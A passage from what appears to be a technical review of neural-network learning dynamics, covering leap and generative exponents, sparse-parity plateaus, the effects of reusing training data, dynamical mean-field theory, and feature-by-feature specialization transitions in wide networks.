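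The proof compares training to a random walk. Each step adds a multiple of the current input to a unit's weight vector. While the signal is weak, these additions have almost no preferred direction. The vector's component along v grows, but the whole vector grows too, so its normalized overlap with v stays near d^(−1/2). This argument fails if a few rare examples produce very large gradients. Barzilai and Shamir ruled that out for two-layer networks with common activations such as ReLU. Their bound also covers deeper networks with a linear first layer, including transformers, if the gradients are well behaved and the first layer is much narrower than the input.

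The target sin(u·x), where u has length √d, is hard despite having information exponent 1. Its linear part is nonzero, but for d = 100 the coefficient is only about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Barzilai and Shamir proved that a two-layer network makes essentially no progress on this target for exp(d^(1/3)) steps, even if its units compute sines. The information exponent therefore predicts the wait only if the first nonzero coefficient is reasonably large.

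### Staircases and leaps

Targets with several relevant directions can be easier than their degree suggests, because finding one direction can help with the next. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on four of d inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first is a staircase. Its label correlates with z₁ alone, so the network finds z₁ after about d examples. Once the network can use z₁, the term z₁z₂ is as easy to learn as a linear term, because the average of label × z₁ × z₂ is 1. The network then finds z₂, z₃ and z₄ in turn, each in the same way. Learning the whole target takes on the order of d examples.

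The second target has no such first step, because its label is uncorrelated with every product of one, two or three inputs. The network has to find all four relevant inputs together. At the start, the gradient's correlation with the target is of order d^(−3/2), or 0.001 for d = 100. The network needs about d³ examples, which is a million for d = 100, compared with about a hundred for the staircase.

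Leap complexity measures this difference. A target's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. For Gaussian inputs, each new direction counts as many times as its degree, so He₃(z₁) and z₁z₂z₃ both have leap 3. According to Abbe and colleagues, a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps of online gradient descent to learn, or about d steps if L is 1.

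A target with several large leaps produces several plateaus. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units and 100 inputs on the sum of z₁, z₁⋯z₅, z₁⋯z₉ and z₁⋯z₁₄. The loss fell in steps, and the successive waits were roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴, as expected for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. They also saw the loss fall in steps in five-layer residual networks (networks with skip connections). With 500 Gaussian inputs, such a network got stuck on He₃(z₁), but adding He₁(z₁) to the target removed the plateau.

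The general formula is a conjecture, and for inputs of ±1 it has to exclude some degenerate targets. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and a modified training procedure. The procedure trains the first layer with the output weights frozen, then trains the output weights, and it clips first-layer weights that grow too large. The target has to be a sum of nested products, in which each term contains all the variables of the previous term and adds a leap of at least 2. The proof that the network fits the target, rather than only finding the relevant inputs, covers a still smaller class. With a constant step size, the proof gives only the total time. To derive the shorter waits for smaller leaps, they had to vary the step size, although their ordinary training runs also showed those shorter waits.

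### When transformed labels make the search easier

With squared loss, the gradient depends on the target only through averages of the label times a function of the input. Averages that use the squared or cubed label can contain information that those averages miss. For example, if the label is y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero, but the average of y³z is 324. This is because a label above 2 can only come from a z above 2, so large labels indicate the direction even though the label is uncorrelated with z overall.

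*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that can be obtained by transforming the label. For z³ − 3z, it is 1. For any polynomial it is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if the polynomial is even. An even function has the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the label can reveal the sign of z. For z²exp(−z²), the generative exponent is 4 because no transformation lowers the information exponent.

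If the generative exponent is k*, a purpose-built algorithm can learn the target from about d^(k*/2) examples, or about d if k* is below 2. Damian and colleagues also proved that two broad classes of algorithms cannot succeed with fewer. For z²exp(−z²) with d = 3,000 inputs, about 9 million examples are enough, compared with 27 billion for online gradient descent.

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extend this to several directions. At each stage, the learner may use any function of the label and the directions it has already found. The stage's leap is the lowest degree at which such a function correlates with a polynomial in the remaining directions, and the generative leap is the largest leap across stages. It never exceeds the ordinary leap, and it is at most 2 for a large class of ReLU networks. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental computational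 limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, describe the resulting "grand staircase" functions. This class is larger than that of the original staircases, because a direction that is hard to find alone can become easy once the learner combines the label with an easier direction.

Some variants of gradient descent transform the labels implicitly, for example by reusing examples. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, found a way that needs only one pass through the data. For each example, they update the output weight first and the hidden weights second. The gradient for the hidden weights contains the output weight as a factor, and the output weight has just changed in proportion to the label, so the label now enters squared. For the target z³ − 3z, squaring lowers the information exponent to 2, which reduces the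 number of examples needed from about d² to nearly d. This works only if the learning rate of the output weight is large, because at small rates the squared term is negligible and the original exponent applies. Two runs with the same data and architecture can therefore have plateaus of very different lengths if their learning rates differ.

### Searching for a direction and dividing up the work

Leap complexity can also describe the committee machine's symmetric plateau. Let s = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and t = (y₁ − y₂)/√2, where y₁ and y₂ are the teacher's pre-activations. The target's linear part contains only s, and the lowest-degree term that contains t is proportional to s(t² − 1), or He₁(s)He₂(t). Since t appears with degree 2, the leap is 2. A leap of 2 predicts exponential growth from a small start and a delay of order ln d, as specialization theory does.

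The calculation has to use s and t, because y₁ and y₂ each appear in their own linear term, which would suggest a leap of 1. Abbe and colleagues propose a version of the leap for Gaussian inputs that does not depend on the choice of axes, and it gives 2. Transforming the labels would not reduce this leap, because swapping the teacher's units turns t into −t and leaves every label unchanged.

The leap gives the right delay for both kinds of waiting, but their causes differ. A single unit learning z² has to wait until it finds the right direction. If a single unit learns from the two-unit committee machine, it turns towards B₁ + B₂ and stays there. That is the best direction for one unit under Saad and Solla's error formula, so there is no second transition. Learning t requires two units that move apart.

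The weights also differ between the two waits. While the network is still searching, its units point in nearly random directions, so any two are almost perpendicular, whereas on the symmetric plateau they are almost parallel. The height of the loss helps tell the waits apart only for the first wait, because a search for a later step of the target also begins after the network has learned part of the target.

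Most proofs about search remove the interaction between units that drives specialization. In the committee machine, the units separate because each responds to the error that the other leaves. Barzilai and Shamir's results for specific targets use the correlation loss, which falls as the output agrees more with the label and does not penalize the output's size. With this loss, each unit's gradient in a two-layer network depends on the labels but not on the other units' outputs. In the proof by Abbe and colleagues, the frozen output weights are so small that the units hardly affect one another. Steps in the loss that match a target's leaps are therefore not evidence of specialization, since units can make those leaps independently.

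The two problems are still mathematically connected. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) defines an exponent b for an activation function σ as the smallest power for which σ(z)ᵇ has a nonzero He₂ coefficient. For a single even unit, b determines how many more examples an efficient algorithm needs as label noise increases. For a committee of p units, b determines how many examples the algorithm needs to tell the units apart, because the units it has not yet identified act like noise.

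When p is large, specialization is possible in principle once there are about p examples per input dimension. Efficient algorithms achieve this only if b = 1. For even activations with larger b, Defilippis and colleagues proved that the best algorithm in a standard class, approximate message passing, needs about pᵇ examples per input dimension.

These results fit the equilibrium theory of large committees well. ReLU has b = 1 and a continuous transition. Erf has b = 2. At equilibrium, a large committee of S-shaped units can specialize once the number of examples per input dimension is proportional to p, but its unspecialized state survives until that number is proportional to p². The proof of the pᵇ law does not cover erf, which is an odd function, so this agreement is suggestive but not a derivation.

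### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, the inputs are n random values of ±1 and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to identify which k. The leap is k, and because the label has only two values, every transformation of it is a linear function of the label, so the generative leap is also k. This makes parity an unusually robust hard target. Defilippis and colleagues note that most other functions with a large information exponent have one only because terms cancel exactly. Adding 0.1z to z³ − 3z, for example, lowers its information exponent from 3 to 1.

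Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of k inputs out of n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. All of the networks, including ReLU networks, transformers and networks with a single hidden unit, could solve the task within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger power for larger k, but for larger n it grew faster than this power law. The leap therefore predicts the trend on small problems, but not a precise exponent.

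Most of the error curves had a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. The single-unit networks also had this shape, so it does not require several units to differentiate from one another. The leap does not guarantee a plateau, since the error of wide networks with polynomial activations fell steadily from the start.

Networks were making progress during the plateaus. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues never saw the early successes that random guessing would sometimes produce. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and very little on which examples the network saw. For a simplified architecture, they proved that gradient flow steadily amplifies the relevant weights, but the error stays at or above 49 percent for almost all of training.

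### Other inputs, Adam and transformers

The leap depends on the input distribution as well as the target. Suppose each input in a three-way parity task is +1 with probability 0.75, so its mean is 0.5. The covariance between the label and each relevant input is then 0.19 instead of zero, and remains zero for irrelevant inputs. The network can find the relevant inputs one at a time and no longer needs a leap of 3. Correlated signals had a similar effect in Bardone and Goldt's mixed cumulant model. Barzilai and Shamir's general theorem allows some non-Gaussian inputs, but it requires a bound on the average gradient, and the exponent k gives that bound only for Gaussian inputs.

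Intermediate information can also shorten the search. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one of the relevant bits turns a three-way parity into a two-way parity, which takes a nearly linear number of examples. Natural tasks that include easier subtasks may therefore have much smaller leaps than the hardest subtask would have alone.

Transformers are normally trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Barak and colleagues trained transformers with Adam and still saw the parity plateau, although training succeeded reliably only with at least 16 examples per step. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained small GPT-style transformers on noisy parities for a fixed 10,000 steps. As the training set grew, test accuracy first rose and then fell, which a formula that counts only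 fresh examples cannot explain.

Adam can also produce long waits unrelated to leaps. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages with vocabularies of 32 to 256 tokens. In the simplest case, the network only had to predict a second token from the first. The learning time grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V when the grammar was dense and to √V when it was sparse.

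A table of scores for token pairs, trained with Adam, explains both rates. Under Adam, how fast a weight changes depends on its gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. In a sparse grammar, only one example in V contains a given first token, which divides the signal by V but the noise only by √V. The ratio therefore falls by a factor of √V, and learning takes √V times as long. The table has no hidden units that could specialize and no hidden direction to search for. So a waiting time that grows as a power of the problem's size is weak evidence for a leap in a transformer, unless the experimenter has ruled out rare tokens as the cause.

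## Fresh samples and repeated data

Most of the waiting times in the previous section assume online learning, but training usually passes over a fixed data set many times. This reuse can shorten some plateaus considerably, and it also allows the gap between training and test error that grokking requires.

### What a fresh example guarantees

The student's error on a new input ξ is a fair sample of the generalization error only until the student trains on that input. In the committee machine, the update adds (η/N)δᵢξ to unit i's weight vector Jᵢ. Since ξ·ξ is close to N, the unit's pre-activation on the same example moves from xᵢ to about xᵢ + ηδᵢ. This shift does not shrink as N grows, and it is larger than the shift on an unrelated input by a factor of about √N. For a single linear unit with η = 0.1, one update removes 10 percent of the error on that example but changes the overlap with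 the teacher only by an amount of order 1/N.

In one-pass training the shift has no consequences because each example is used only once. If an example is reused, its pre-activations also depend on the earlier updates made on it, which Q, R and T do not capture. The classical equations then no longer close, and the training error falls below the test error. To describe grokking, the theory would also have to track how earlier updates on each example affect the student's later output on it.

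### Two steps on the same example

The same shift can help the student find a direction. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a training rule that computes two gradients on each example. In the simplest case, the student is a single unit σ(s) with s = w·x, the input x has d independent Gaussian components, and the label y depends only on z = v·x. Training uses the correlation loss, so a gradient step moves w along yσ′(s)x.

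1. A trial step with learning rate ρ/d gives w̃ = w + (ρ/d)yσ′(s)x.
2. Since x·x is about d, the pre-activation on the same example is now s + ρyσ′(s), which contains the label.
3. The rule computes a second gradient at w̃ and applies it to the original w, so w moves along yσ′(s + ρyσ′(s))x.

Expanding the factor in front of x for small ρ gives

yσ′(s) + ρy²σ″(s)σ′(s) + ½ρ²y³σ‴(s)σ′(s)² + …

The first term is the ordinary one-pass update. The others contain the squared and cubed label, although nobody has transformed the labels in advance.

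The target y = z³ − 3z has information exponent 3. At the start, w is almost perpendicular to v, with an overlap of about d^(−1/2), so s and y are nearly independent. The average push along v from the first term is proportional to the square of the overlap, or 1/d. The average of y³z is 324, so the cubed label contributes a push of 162ρ² times the average of σ‴(s)σ′(s)². Unless that average is zero, this push stays the same size as d grows. The student then needs about d examples to find v, compared with about d² in one pass. The proof covers half of all random starts, so a network with a few units is likely to contain at least one unit that finds v.

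Real training does not usually take two steps in a row on the same example. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same effect when an example returns in a later pass, because the updates in between, on nearly unrelated examples, should hardly disturb the shift from the first step. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) had already proved that two passes over a large batch can overcome the limits set by the information exponent.

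### Targets that benefit and targets that do not

Arnaboldi and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations on targets of one or more projections z₁, z₂ and so on. The results matched these predicted numbers of examples:

| Target | One pass | Two steps per example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z₁) | d | d |
| He₂(z₁) | d ln d | d ln d |
| He₃(z₁) | d² | d |
| He₄(z₁) | d³ | d ln d |
| z₁ + He₃(z₂) | d for z₁, d² for z₂ | d for both |
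| z₁z₂z₃ | d² | d ln d |

The two-step rule provably finds relevant directions of any polynomial target with at most about d ln² d examples. For ReLU or He₂ targets, it brings no comparable improvement over one-pass training, which already learns them quickly.

Reusing data does not make the three-way parity sign(z₁z₂z₃) learnable in nearly linear time. If the label y is z₁z₂z₃, a large y² indicates that z₁² is probably large, so squaring the label helps reveal the z₁ direction. Squaring the parity gives no information, because the parity is always +1 or −1 and its square is always 1. Adding He₂(z₁) to the parity solves the problem, because the student finds z₁ first and can then find the other two directions in another d ln d examples. With reuse, adding He₄(z₁) instead also works, although one-pass training learns that term too slowly for it to serve as a first step.

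Reusing data also does not help with the committee machine's symmetric plateau, because transforming the labels does not reduce its leap. Reuse may change the constants, but transforming the labels cannot remove the logarithmic delay.

### Learning rates and full-batch training

The transformed labels enter the update multiplied by powers of ρ, the size of the trial step, so a very small step makes them negligible. For z³ − 3z, a formula from Tsiolis and colleagues implies that training needs about d/ρ² examples, ignoring logarithms, when ρ is between d^(−1/2) and 1. With input dimension d = 10,000, that is 10,000 examples at ρ = 1 and a million at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.01 it is 100 million, and the advantage over one-pass training disappears.

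In the one-pass method of Tsiolis and colleagues, the output weight's learning rate has the same threshold of d^(−1/2), so a larger learning rate can have the same effect as repeating data. At the threshold, the dominant term of the update changes. Tsiolis and colleagues call this a phase transition, but it is not a jump during a training run.

Full-batch gradient flow uses every example at every moment, yet the best upper bounds that Tsiolis and colleagues cite for the number of examples still depend on the information exponent. They suspect the learning rate is the reason, since infinitely small steps don't allow a label transformation within one step. But the effects of small steps accumulate, and after training time t on n examples, an example's own updates have shifted its pre-activation by roughly td/n, which is not negligible when n is proportional to d. The dependence on the information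 exponent may therefore come from the proofs rather than the algorithm. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, point out that such proofs typically need the gradient on the data set to stay close to its average over all inputs, which requires extra examples.

Kovačević and colleagues settled the case where the target is z². On the correlation loss, with w held at length one, full-batch training repeatedly multiplies w by the matrix (2/n)Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, so w turns towards the direction with the largest eigenvalue. When the matrix is averaged over all inputs, this is the target direction, whose eigenvalue is 6, while the others are 2. In a finite data set, however, the largest label is about 2 ln n, and that one example contributes about 4d ln(n)/n in its own direction. If n is much smaller than d ln d, this contribution exceeds 6, and w ends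 up uncorrelated with the target. Full-batch training therefore needs about d ln d examples, as many as one-pass training.

Capping the labels and the student's activation at a constant removes these outliers. Full-batch training then succeeds with a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass training still needs d ln d. The target is even, so two-step label transformation could not have produced this gain. Reusing data therefore helps in more than one way, although here it saves only a factor of ln d.

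### Transformers trained on repeated examples

In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers of about 35 million parameters on two problems with integers up to a million. The first problem was to find the greatest common divisor, and they counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the model predicted correctly. The second was to multiply two numbers modulo 67. They fixed the total number of training examples at a billion for the first problem and 600 million for the second, and varied how many were distinct.

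| Distinct examples | Divisors correct, out of 100 | Accuracy modulo 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 62 | 40% |
| 50 million | 60 | 60% |
| 100 million | 37 | 5% |
| Unlimited | 27 | 3% |

Too much repetition also fails. With 10 million distinct examples or fewer, the multiplication models overfitted and did not learn.

On multiplication, accuracy rose in sudden steps between plateaus, which the averages hide. The last two plateaus were at 51 and 99 percent. Of 25 models trained on 50 million distinct examples, 22 reached at least 50 percent and 7 reached 99. None of the 30 models with unlimited data reached either level. When Charton and Kempe extended training to two billion examples, 5 of 19 models with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but none of 19 with unlimited data did.

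A small repeated set can also help when the rest of the data are fresh. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 2.5 million, repeating each about 60 times, and generated the rest anew. Of the 26 models they trained this way on multiplication, 58 percent reached 99 percent accuracy. For common divisors, a fixed set of only 50,000 examples raised the score from 25 to 67. Choosing the repeated examples by hand worked little or no better than choosing them at random.

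These experiments differ from grokking, in which fewer distinct examples make the wait longer. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) describes arithmetic transformers that fit their training sets early but generalize only after a delay, whose length depends on the number of distinct examples. Charton and Kempe saw no such delay, and their training sets had millions of examples rather than hundreds or thousands. Using fewer distinct examples can apparently shorten the wait while the set is still large enough to generalize from, but lengthen it once the set is small enough to memorize easily.

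### A speed-up without useful labels

Label transformation cannot explain all of this. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that small data sets speed up learning even on sparse parity, where no transformation of the label helps. The effect also occurs in full-batch training, which visits every example equally often whatever the size of the set. On a parity of 6 out of 20 inputs, a two-layer network learned in 1,500 steps from 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Because each step on the small set also takes less computation, training on it used about a hundredth of the total computation.

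They argue that chance correlations in a small data set make the output weights grow, which enlarges the first layer's gradient and speeds up the search for relevant inputs. For a two-way parity, the output weight's gradient is about 1/d when averaged over all possible inputs, but about 1/√n on n random examples. With d = 1,000 input coordinates and n = 10,000 examples, the gradient on the random examples is about ten times larger.

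If this is right, the labels in the first phase need not be informative. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a small set with random labels, then on the large set with true labels, and saw a similar speed-up. They also closed the gap for parity without repeating data, by starting with smaller first-layer weights and larger weights elsewhere. In transformers trained on fresh parity data, normalizing the attention layer's queries and keys removed the initial plateau and most of the gap, but this hurt performance on modular addition.

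This looks much more like a plateau from small initial weights than like specialization, because the hidden units in the model that Liu and colleagues analyzed do not affect one another. *Sometimes less is more* reports that greater data diversity slows parity learning in transformers even without a fixed limit on training steps, so the effect is not just due to stopping too early.

Repeating part of an example can shorten a plateau even if no complete example is repeated. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which only one token of a sequence determines the answer. They drew new sequences throughout, but put the same vector in the relevant position with probability p. In their simplified model with d-dimensional tokens, this divides the plateau's length by √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about 4 for d = 64 and p = 0.5. The repeated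 vector gives one direction a larger variance, so the model learns that direction first, and its attention then shifts to the relevant position. A small transformer showed the same trend, but repetition also created a risk of overfitting. At least three mechanisms could therefore explain a shorter plateau after repetition, and none of them requires units to specialize.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

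To describe reused data exactly, physicists replace the classical equations with dynamical mean-field theory, which they first developed for disordered physical systems. It applies when the number of examples and the input dimension N go to infinity in a fixed ratio. For a student with one unit and full-batch training, the pre-activation on training example μ at step t has the form

x_μ(t) = ζ_μ(t) + Σ M(t, r) δ_μ(r), summed over earlier steps r.

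The first part, ζ_μ(t), is what the pre-activation would be if the student had never trained on this example. It is Gaussian, with covariance J(t)·J(r) between times t and r. The sum is the memory term, where M(t, r) measures how strongly a correction made at step r still shifts the output on the same example at step t. One step after the correction, M equals η, the shift derived at the start of this section. Later training can weaken or amplify that shift.

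The test error depends on ζ alone, while the training error depends on ζ plus the memory term. The theory can therefore represent a student that fits its training set without generalizing, which is the first phase of grokking. With fresh examples, the memory term is zero and the equations reduce to the classical ones.

The equations are harder to solve because each order parameter now depends on two times. A run of 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of times for every overlap. The errors δ determine how the weights move, the weights determine the covariances and M, and these determine the errors, so theorists have to solve for all of them together, usually numerically.

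Mathematicians have made the theory rigorous for several kinds of gradient descent, and *The Benefits of Reusing Batches* uses it for its two-pass result. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the equations for training and test loss in a model that learns its features from a finite data set. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) uses the theory to find how many examples per input dimension full-batch gradient descent needs before it recovers the first nontrivial directions of a multi-index target. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) covers training on small reused batches.

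The standard equations with memory terms, like the classical equations, hold only over a fixed span of training. Escape from a symmetric plateau takes a time that grows as ln N, so the equations do not cover it. Deriving a full specialization transition with reused data therefore requires more than adding memory terms.

### How often language models see the same text

Large-scale pretraining is the part of language-model training closest to one-pass learning. Charton and Kempe note that the first GPT model saw each example about 100 times and GPT-2 about 20 times, whereas more recent models see most of their pretraining text once and a few specialized collections two or three times. The theory requires only that each passage be an independent draw, so common phrases can recur without violating this assumption, but the many copied passages in web text do violate it.

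Such copies do not necessarily help. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes repetition as increasingly hard to avoid in pretraining and studies runs in which repeated documents make up 10 percent of the tokens. The damage depends on the number of repetitions and the size of the repeated collection. Liu and colleagues do not expect to see the small-data speed-up directly in much web text, partly because it already contains many near-duplicates.

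Fine-tuning is often much further from one-pass learning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on worked solutions to reasoning problems. Every run had 51,200 updates. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17 percent on three mathematics and science tests, while 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave 39 percent. More passes stopped improving accuracy once the model could predict almost every token of its training set.

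Much of this improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. The model completed 24 percent of its attempts within the length limit after one pass and 89 percent after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests the model was learning the form of a solution more than its content. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open. They did not report a plateau followed by a jump, so the result is evidence that repetition helps fine-tuning but not that it triggers a transition.

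## Many hidden units: when teacher width grows with input dimension

The output of a committee machine with a few hidden units depends on only a few projections of the input, so the machine cannot represent most targets, however large the input dimension. Practical networks often have layers about as wide as their inputs. Theorists therefore study extensive width, where the number of hidden units k grows in proportion to the input dimension d.

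The overlaps no longer simplify the problem there. If k equals d, there are as many student-teacher overlaps as there are student weights.

Small overlaps also start to matter when k grows in proportion to d. If k random overlaps each have size about d^(−1/2), their squares sum to about k/d. This sum vanishes as d grows with k fixed, but stays of order one when k is proportional to d. A wide student can therefore approximate its teacher partly through many tiny overlaps, even if none of its units resembles any teacher unit.

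### How much data specialization requires

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated the lowest average error that any learner could reach at extensive width. They let the number of examples n grow like d², so there are about as many examples as weights. They point out that language models trained with the best use of computation are also trained on data in proportion to their parameters. The learner in the calculation is Bayes-optimal, meaning it weighs every possible set of teacher weights by its probability given the data, then averages the predictions. It has unlimited computing time and is given the correct architecture, noise level and weight distribution. The result is a limit on what can be learned from the data, and Barbier and colleagues make no theoretical claim about how training proceeds.

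To reduce the number of unknowns in the overlap matrix, the analysis assumes that each student unit can align with at most one teacher unit. The units are then renumbered so that the matched overlaps lie on the diagonal, and all other entries are about d^(−1/2). The degree-ℓ Hermite part of the activation contributes ℓ-th powers of the overlaps to the error. For each student unit, the squares of the small entries add up to order one, while the cubes add up to only about d^(−1/2) and are negligible for large d. The data determine the linear part completely. The remaining unknowns are one number for the quadratic part and one matched overlap for each value of the output weights.

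With little data, the learner is in a universal phase, where the error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or ±1. It captures the teacher's linear and quadratic parts, which combine all the teacher units, and the higher-degree parts act as noise. Above a critical value of n/d², the learner enters the specialization phase, where student units align with individual teacher units and the higher-degree parts become predictable. An earlier paper by the same group, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), found that this transition is discontinuous. Tanh has no quadratic part, so its error stays constant up to the transition and then drops. With ReLU, the error already falls during the universal phase.

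The teacher's output weights determine the number of specialization transitions. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), Barbier and colleagues found that the student needs less data to specialize to teacher units with larger output weights. Almost all units specialize together if their output weights are equal, whereas a continuous distribution of weights produces an infinite sequence of transitions.

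Barbier and colleagues also tested whether algorithms reach the specialized state. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings according to their probability given the data, on networks with 150 inputs. For ReLU with equal output weights, runs that started at the teacher's weights stayed specialized, but runs that started at random stayed in the universal state. They also trained networks with Adam and halved the error, because a single network does not average over many predictions. The result was close to the universal value. For tanh, the sampler reached the specialized state from both starts. When the output weights were equal and an algorithm found the specialized state, the training time it needed grew exponentially with d. For Gaussian output weights, the simulations were inconclusive.

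### A threshold for each feature

In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) worked out the sequence of transitions for arbitrary output weights. They call each teacher unit's weight vector a feature. The squares of the output weights v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … sum to one, and the labels contain noise of variance Δ.

Their argument isolates one feature at a time. Whatever the learner cannot yet predict about the other features acts as additional noise on the labels. If ε is the remaining error, the total noise variance is Δ + ε, while feature i contributes a signal of strength vᵢ². The learner can recover feature i only if its signal-to-noise ratio

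sᵢ = (n/d) vᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold λ that depends on the activation function.

The overlap q between the true feature and a typical weight vector drawn from the learner's distribution is the value that maximizes

sᵢ g(q) + q + ln(1 − q).

Here g(q) measures how well an overlap of q predicts the feature's output, and the other terms are an entropy penalty, as in the equilibrium theory of committee machines. For the cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, g(q) is q³. Near q = 0, the penalty is about q²/2, which is larger than any fixed multiple of q³, so q = 0 is always a local maximum. A second maximum forms at larger q and becomes the higher one at sᵢ = 1.46, where the best overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.64. The transition is therefore first-order.

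The jump requires an activation, such as tanh, that has no quadratic part. A linear part does not prevent the jump, because the learner can estimate the linear part of the whole teacher separately. In a simplified problem with one feature, Nguyen and Barbier found no transition for ReLU and a continuous transition for |x|.

As the data grow, the features cross the threshold in order of their output weights. Nguyen and Barbier call the number of learnable features the effective width, k_c. Each learned feature still adds an error of about d/n, since the learner has to estimate its d weights from n examples, and each unlearned feature adds about vᵢ².

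If the output weights follow a power law, vᵢ ∝ i^(−β) with β above 1/2, then k_c grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and the error falls like n^(1/(2β) − 1) until n is about k^(2β)d. At that point the learner has found all k features. More data then only refine them, and the error falls like 1/n.

For β = 1, vᵢ² is proportional to 1/i², so finding the i-th feature takes a number of examples proportional to i². Four times the data therefore doubles the number of learnable features. The error from learned features, k_c d/n, halves because its numerator doubles while its denominator quadruples. The unlearned features contribute the sum of 1/j² over all j above k_c, which is about 1/k_c and also halves. For a teacher with 100 features, ignoring constants, the numbers are:

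| Examples per input dimension | Learnable features | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 0.0025 |

### How sharp steps add up to a smooth curve

Each feature's overlap in this model jumps abruptly from zero to a substantial value, yet the error follows a smooth power law. For β = 1, learning feature i removes an amount proportional to 1/i² from a total error proportional to 1/i, so the error falls by a fraction of roughly 1/i. Learning the next feature takes (1 + 1/i)² times as much data, an increase of about 2/i. Around the hundredth feature, each step removes roughly 1 percent of the error, and the next one comes after about 2 percent more data. On logarithmic axes, the error curve becomes hard to distinguish from a straight line with slope −1/2.

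A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with sharp transitions inside the network, but it isn't evidence for them, because the two power laws would also hold if each feature emerged gradually around its threshold. Telling these cases apart requires measuring individual features or using a test whose score depends on just one of them. Under the quantization hypothesis, discussed in a later section, the loss curves of language models are a similar sum of discrete steps.

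The steps in the error blend into a smooth curve only when the features have different strengths and no single feature accounts for much of the error. If all output weights are equal, the thresholds coincide and the error falls in one large drop.

### One joint jump with two hidden layers

A second hidden layer can produce a large drop even when the output weights are unequal. Nguyen and Barbier extended the theory to two hidden layers with an activation that has no linear or quadratic part. Nothing is learnable until n reaches a constant times k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. The entire first layer and the strongest second-layer features then become learnable all at once. Neither layer can be learned first, because the second layer's inputs are noise until the first layer is learned, and the labels provide no usable information about the first layer until some second-layer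 feature is learned.

For β = 1, the number of second-layer features in this jump grows as √d, and the jump removes most of the error. The remaining features jump later, each removing about 1/d of the remaining error. In an example with 100 inputs and 100 units in each hidden layer, these later jumps were too small to see in the error curve. After the joint jump, the error falls as k₁d/n for any output weights, because the error in estimating the first layer sets the rate.

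Barbier and colleagues found that the layers can specialize separately when the activation is tanh, whose linear part gives the learner some information about the product of the two weight matrices. The layer nearest the input specializes first, and the deeper layer needs more data.

### What Adam reaches

Nguyen and Barbier compared their limits with ordinary students trained with Adam. The teacher had 100 tanh units, 200 inputs and output weights with β = 1. They trained the students for 10,000 passes over a fixed data set and rescaled each hidden weight vector to a fixed length after every pass.

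With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher did better than one of equal width. The equal-width student had enough units for all 100 features, but there was too little data to learn the weak ones, so the extra units fitted noise. For students below the best width, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, as the theory predicts for β = 1. For students near the effective width, the error also followed both predicted power laws in the amount of data, with exponents −1/2 and −1. The match was worse at the largest data sizes, where about the weakest 5 percent of the features remained unlearned. Adam may need a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the Bayes-optimal learner, or the training procedure may be at fault, but the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

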